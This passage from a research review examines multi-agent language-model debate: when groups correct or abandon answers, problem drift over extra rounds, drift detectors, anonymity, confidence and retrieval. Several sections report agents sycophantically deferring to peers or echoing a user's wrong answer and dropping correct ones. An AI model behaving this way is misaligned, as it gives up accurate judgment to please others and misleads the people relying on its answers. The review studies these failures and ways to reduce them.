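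| Dataset | Wrong majority corrected | Correct majority lost | Correct minority overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 12.8 | 2.0 | 16.3 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 24.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 16.3 | 1.8 | 15.2 |
| MedQA | 56.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Ethics | 3.3 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| Overall | 20.7 | 3.6 | 13.5 |

Overall, 44.2% of debates ended with a wrong answer. In about 8% of those failures, a majority of agents had held the correct answer, and in about 31%, a correct minority was overruled, with some overlap between the two groups. In the remaining 61% to 69%, apparently no agent began with the correct answer, which is close to the 65% in *M3MAD-Bench*.

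The groups corrected nearly six wrong majorities for every correct one they abandoned, but on ethical questions they abandoned almost four correct majorities for every wrong one they corrected. The MedQA figures are hard to interpret. The first majority was right in only 7% of those debates and the final answer in 63%, so many first answers may have been unusable rather than mistaken. Some groups could also consult documents or use a calculator, and there was no self-reflection control, so the corrections can't all be attributed to persuasion.

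Larger groups were worse at recognising a correct minority. With three agents, a correct minority prevailed in 7.9% of debates and lost in 11.4%. With seven agents, it prevailed in 2.5% and lost in 17.7%. Pappu and colleagues also found that experts had less influence in larger teams.

### Why most wrong answers come from long debates

Most of Pitre and colleagues' debates stopped when the agents agreed, or after five rounds at the latest. Debates that ended after one round reached the right answer 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer ones. The longer debates produced 89.2% of all wrong answers.

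This doesn't mean that the extra rounds made the agents worse, because debates last longer when agents disagree, and agents disagree more often on hard questions. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that discussion never changes an agent's mind. Three independent agents are each right 95% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 50% of the time on the hard half. They agree immediately on 55% of the questions, and 89% of those answers are right. On the other questions, a majority vote is right only 57% of the time. Those questions produce three-quarters of the wrong answers, even though the discussion had no effect.

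To find out whether extra rounds do harm, researchers have to compare answers to the same question before and after those rounds. The table above compares the group's majority answers this way, and most of the changes were improvements.

Question difficulty also complicates the comparison of errors in successful and failed debates. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of the 500 successful debates they labelled. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents agreed too early in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones. The researchers conclude that the main difference is whether a group recovers from its mistakes.

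However, the model that labelled the failed debates was told that they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful debates wasn't told the outcome. The researchers also compared 152 pairs of debates without telling the labelling model the outcomes. In each pair, one debate reached the right answer to a question and the other reached a wrong answer to the same question. Premature agreement appeared in 134 of these 304 debates, almost equally often in those that ended right and those that ended wrong. Early agreement therefore doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of error. In the venue problem, agents that quickly agree on 10 may have checked their work no more carefully than agents that quickly agree on 8.

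### What happens when agents keep talking

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, made agents continue after they had agreed. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with different expert roles debated for seven rounds, although in 99% of cases they first agreed within two. The researchers scored the group's answer after every round and calculated

FOCUS in round r = score in round r − score in round r − 1

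If these values add up to less than zero over a series of rounds, the debate has "problem drift". If later rounds bring the score back to its earlier level, the debate has recovered. A group that answers 10, then 8, then 10 again has values of −1 and +1, so it drifts and then recovers.

The term suggests that agents lose track of the question, but the measure depends only on the score. On questions with one right answer, drift is simply a harmful flip by the group. In translation and summarising, the score measures similarity to a reference text, so even a small change in wording can count as drift. These are some of the results, in percent:

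| Task | Debates that drifted | Drifting debates that recovered | Better after round 7 than round 1 | Worse after round 7 than round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 6.6 | 18.5 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra) | 8.4 | 39.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| WinoGrande | 14.9 | 39.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Following instructions | 20.8 | 44.7 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| Translation | 76.3 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 69.9 |

Recovery was most common on ethical questions, at 45.4%. On all ten tasks, more debates got worse than got better. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 4.65 points between the first round and the seventh. These results differ from those of Pitre and colleagues, perhaps because their debates usually ended at consensus, before further discussion could turn an agreed correct answer into a wrong one.

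Eight human experts then read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and identified eight kinds of problem. An excerpt could show more than one.

| Problem | Excerpts |
|---|---|
| Lack of progress, such as repetition | 60 |
| Poor feedback, such as excessive criticism or agreement | 45 |
| Lack of clarity, such as overanalysis or trivial changes | 43 |
| Not following the task | 35 |
| Gaps in knowledge | 28 |
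| Logical errors | 28 |
| Poor engagement with other agents | 25 |
| Language errors | 23 |

In 29 excerpts, the experts found none of these problems. Repetition can't change an answer by itself, but the researchers noticed that agents with nothing new to add kept suggesting small changes, some of which made the answer worse. The experts read only debates that had drifted, so the table doesn't show whether these problems are less common when a debate goes well.

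### Warning systems

Becker and colleagues built a detector that compares the group's answers from consecutive rounds and classifies whether the newer one is worse. When it flags a decline, either a fourth agent advises the debaters using the list of eight problems, or the system discards the round and generates it again.

On MMLU-Pro, the detector was right 91% of the time and caught 57% of drifts, but only 15% of its warnings were correct. These figures imply that drift occurs in about 2% of rounds, so a detector that never gave a warning would be right about 98% of the time.

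The researchers first tested the two responses without the detector, using the answer key to identify drift. Of 373 debates, 49 drifted without help, about 40 with the advising agent, and about 36 when the system repeated the round. The advising agent prevented about a fifth of the drifts. The paper's higher figure of 31% seems to refer to weaker agents.

With the real detector, the advising agent helped the smaller Qwen2-7B most. Over seven rounds, it reduced this model's loss of accuracy from 3.66 points to 0.08. For Llama-3.1-70B, repeating the round worked better and reduced the loss from 4.65 points to 2.59. But even the best result only left a group about as accurate as it had been after round 1, when it could have stopped. The net gain also doesn't show how many corrections the false warnings prevented.

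Pitre and colleagues tried to predict errors one round ahead from the pattern of answers and stated confidence. Their model's predictions of premature agreement were correct in 66% of debates, while never giving a warning would have been correct in 56%. But early agreement was about equally common in debates that reached right and wrong answers, so even a perfect forecast of it wouldn't show which groups needed help.

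### Sycophantic agents

Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B in five-round debates. The table shows accuracy in percent, starting with the better model alone, and the disagreement collapse rate, which is the share of initial disagreements that ended with at least one agent wrong.

| Group | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Collapse rate | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
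| Two Qwen | 66.5 → 66.6 | 62.7 | 85.5 → 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Two Llama | 62.9 → 62.0 | 62.1 | 85.0 → 83.7 | 86.4 |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 66.5 → 65.8 | 55.3 | 85.5 → 81.0 | 80.4 |
| Three Qwen | 66.5 → 72.1 | 31.7 | 85.5 → 85.6 | 43.4 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5 → 73.0 | 27.5 | 85.5 → 85.9 | 43.3 |

On CommonsenseQA, every pair did worse than its better member alone. The groups of three did much better, especially on MMLU-Pro, but unlike two disagreeing agents, they can form a majority. Without a comparison with voting, the table doesn't show how much the discussion contributed.

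The researchers attribute the collapses to sycophancy. On CommonsenseQA, agents with higher sycophancy scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. GPT-5-mini assigned these scores by rating how far agents merely echoed their peers. The two measures partly overlap, because an agent that switches to a peer's answer raises both. The correlation also leaves out switches from wrong answers to correct ones, which may also be more common among agents that echo their peers.

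Changing the agents' personalities through prompts brought only small benefits. In pairs of Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, the best of 45 personality combinations scored 83.9% and the worst 82.0%, compared with 83.6% without a personality prompt. For Qwen with Llama, the best combination scored 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without one. Even these gains are probably smaller than they look, because they come from picking the best of many results. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable and disagreeable agents, but in the best Qwen and Llama pair both agents were disagreeable.

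Kasprova and colleagues studied how sycophancy towards a user can spread through a group. A simulated user endorsed a wrong answer to an MMLU question, and six models, ranging from 3 to 32 billion parameters, each judged whether the user was right. Over several rounds, the models saw their peers' latest verdicts and revised their own. If one model sides with the user to be agreeable, the others see its verdict as another vote for the wrong answer. When the models were given no further information, accuracy fell as the discussion went on.

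To prevent this, the researchers used other questions to measure how often each model abandoned its own view to agree with a user, then gave the agents a ranking of their peers based on the results. Accuracy then rose over the rounds, producing the 10.5-point gain mentioned earlier. The smallest Llama gained 22 points. Creating the rankings requires no answer key beyond knowing that the user is wrong.

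But Kasprova and colleagues always had the user endorse a wrong answer, so any change that made agents contradict the user would have raised accuracy. Real rankings worked better than random ones, which suggests that agents did use the information about their peers. Still, the experiment shows only that rankings reduce harmful agreement. If the user were right, the same rankings might lead agents to dismiss peers that correctly agreed with the user. When Hao and colleagues warned agents against following peers, corrections fell along with harmful flips.

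### Hiding who said what

An agent in a standard debate can tell its own previous answer from its peers' answers, and it may give theirs too much weight or hold on to its own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) removes the labels that show who wrote each answer, so the agent can't tell which one is its own. In the paper's examples, some agents in labelled debates worked out the correct answer but then deferred to a peer, while agents in anonymous debates paid more attention to the arguments. These examples are a few transcripts, which is too few to show how often this happens.

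Under the counting model, anonymity should reduce both kinds of flip. In the earlier example, a strong agent with a belief of 0.9 and a weak one with a belief of 0.5 moved to 0.83 and 0.57 when each counted both answers equally. If they instead defer to each other, so that each counts its peer's answer twice and ignores its own, their beliefs become 0.77 and 0.63. Removing the labels would restore the equal weights, so the strong agent's belief would fall less and the weak agent's would rise less, by the same amount. Their average belief stays at 0.70 either way.

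If agents favour their own answers instead, anonymity would increase both kinds of flip. In this example, anonymity can improve average accuracy only if agents also get better at judging the arguments, which the paper's examples suggest sometimes happens.

### Stated confidence and varied first answers

Zhu and colleagues report that their two changes, choosing varied first answers and training agents to state and use confidence, beat both standard debate and voting on six benchmarks. The two changes should affect flips differently.

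Varied first answers create more opportunities for corrective flips, which matters because so many failed debates start without a correct answer. But variety doesn't protect correct answers, and it could weaken a correct majority. Suppose seven of ten first answers to the venue problem are 10, the correct answer, and the others are 8, 9 and 12. Choosing the five most varied answers would probably keep all three wrong ones and only two of the seven correct ones.

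Mixing models is another way to add variety, but it doesn't always help. In *M3MAD-Bench*, standard debates among different small models averaged 72.9% on three text datasets, the same as the best group of identical models.

Confidence can reduce harmful flips and increase corrective ones if agents are more confident when they are right. Without special training, debate seems to weaken this signal. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, average confidence rose from about 88 to 93 out of 100 when the final answer was right, and from about 79 to 89 when it was wrong. The gap shrank from nine points to four. Confidence is probably most useful before agents have read each other's answers.

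How well an agent's confidence signals flawed reasoning can also depend on its role. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, 2026) studied debates about scoring work against a rubric and measured confidence by the probabilities that models assign to their own words. Given one response with a critical reasoning failure and one without, this measure picked out the flawed response about 80% of the time for agents in the "Constructor" role but only 63% for those in the "Auditor" role. A system that treats both agents' confidence alike could therefore rely on the wrong agent.

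### Training against collapse

*The Value of Variance* (2026) tries to prevent failures by training the agents instead of adding a judge. It measures uncertainty within one agent's reasoning, between pairs of agents, and in the group's decision. Training uses these measurements to discourage what the paper calls debate collapse.

Uncertainty can reveal a problem, but it doesn't show which answer is right. If one agent answers 10 and another answers 8, agreement on either number removes the disagreement. If all agents answer 8, there is no disagreement to detect, even if 8 is wrong. Training that rewarded only lower uncertainty would therefore encourage harmful flips as well as corrective ones, so the reward also needs to favour correct answers. Persuasion-balanced training does this by using known answers to reward agents both for resisting persuasion and for accepting it when justified.

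Such training also has to overcome a tendency that models acquire early. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models, too, follow peers who are wrong, and traced this behavior to a few middle layers. Later training to make the models helpful partly reduced it.

### Adding checks and evidence

In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) used GPT-4o to label what agents wrote in 41,330 discussions between copies of two 32B Qwen models. In peer debates on MMLU and StrategyQA, at most 0.05% of responses contained an explicit check of an answer or its reasoning, compared with 30% to 42% in judged debates on the same questions. Agents might check an answer without writing the check down, but then their peers can't learn from it.

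Chun and Ahmed's remedy adds missing reasoning and checks to the agents' messages, and recovered up to 86.2% of failed cases. This figure counts only corrections, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the same additions would overturn. In one comparison, the collaborative protocol, which also asks debaters to propose checks, caught more errors but raised an equal number of new false alarms.

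Of the design choices that Pitre and colleagues compared, letting agents retrieve documents reduced failures the most. It cut the failure rate on HotpotQA and MuSiQue from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven, assigning roles or adding a supervisor didn't significantly reduce failures. Retrieval can help with the many failures in which every agent starts out wrong, because a document can supply a correct answer that none of them had.
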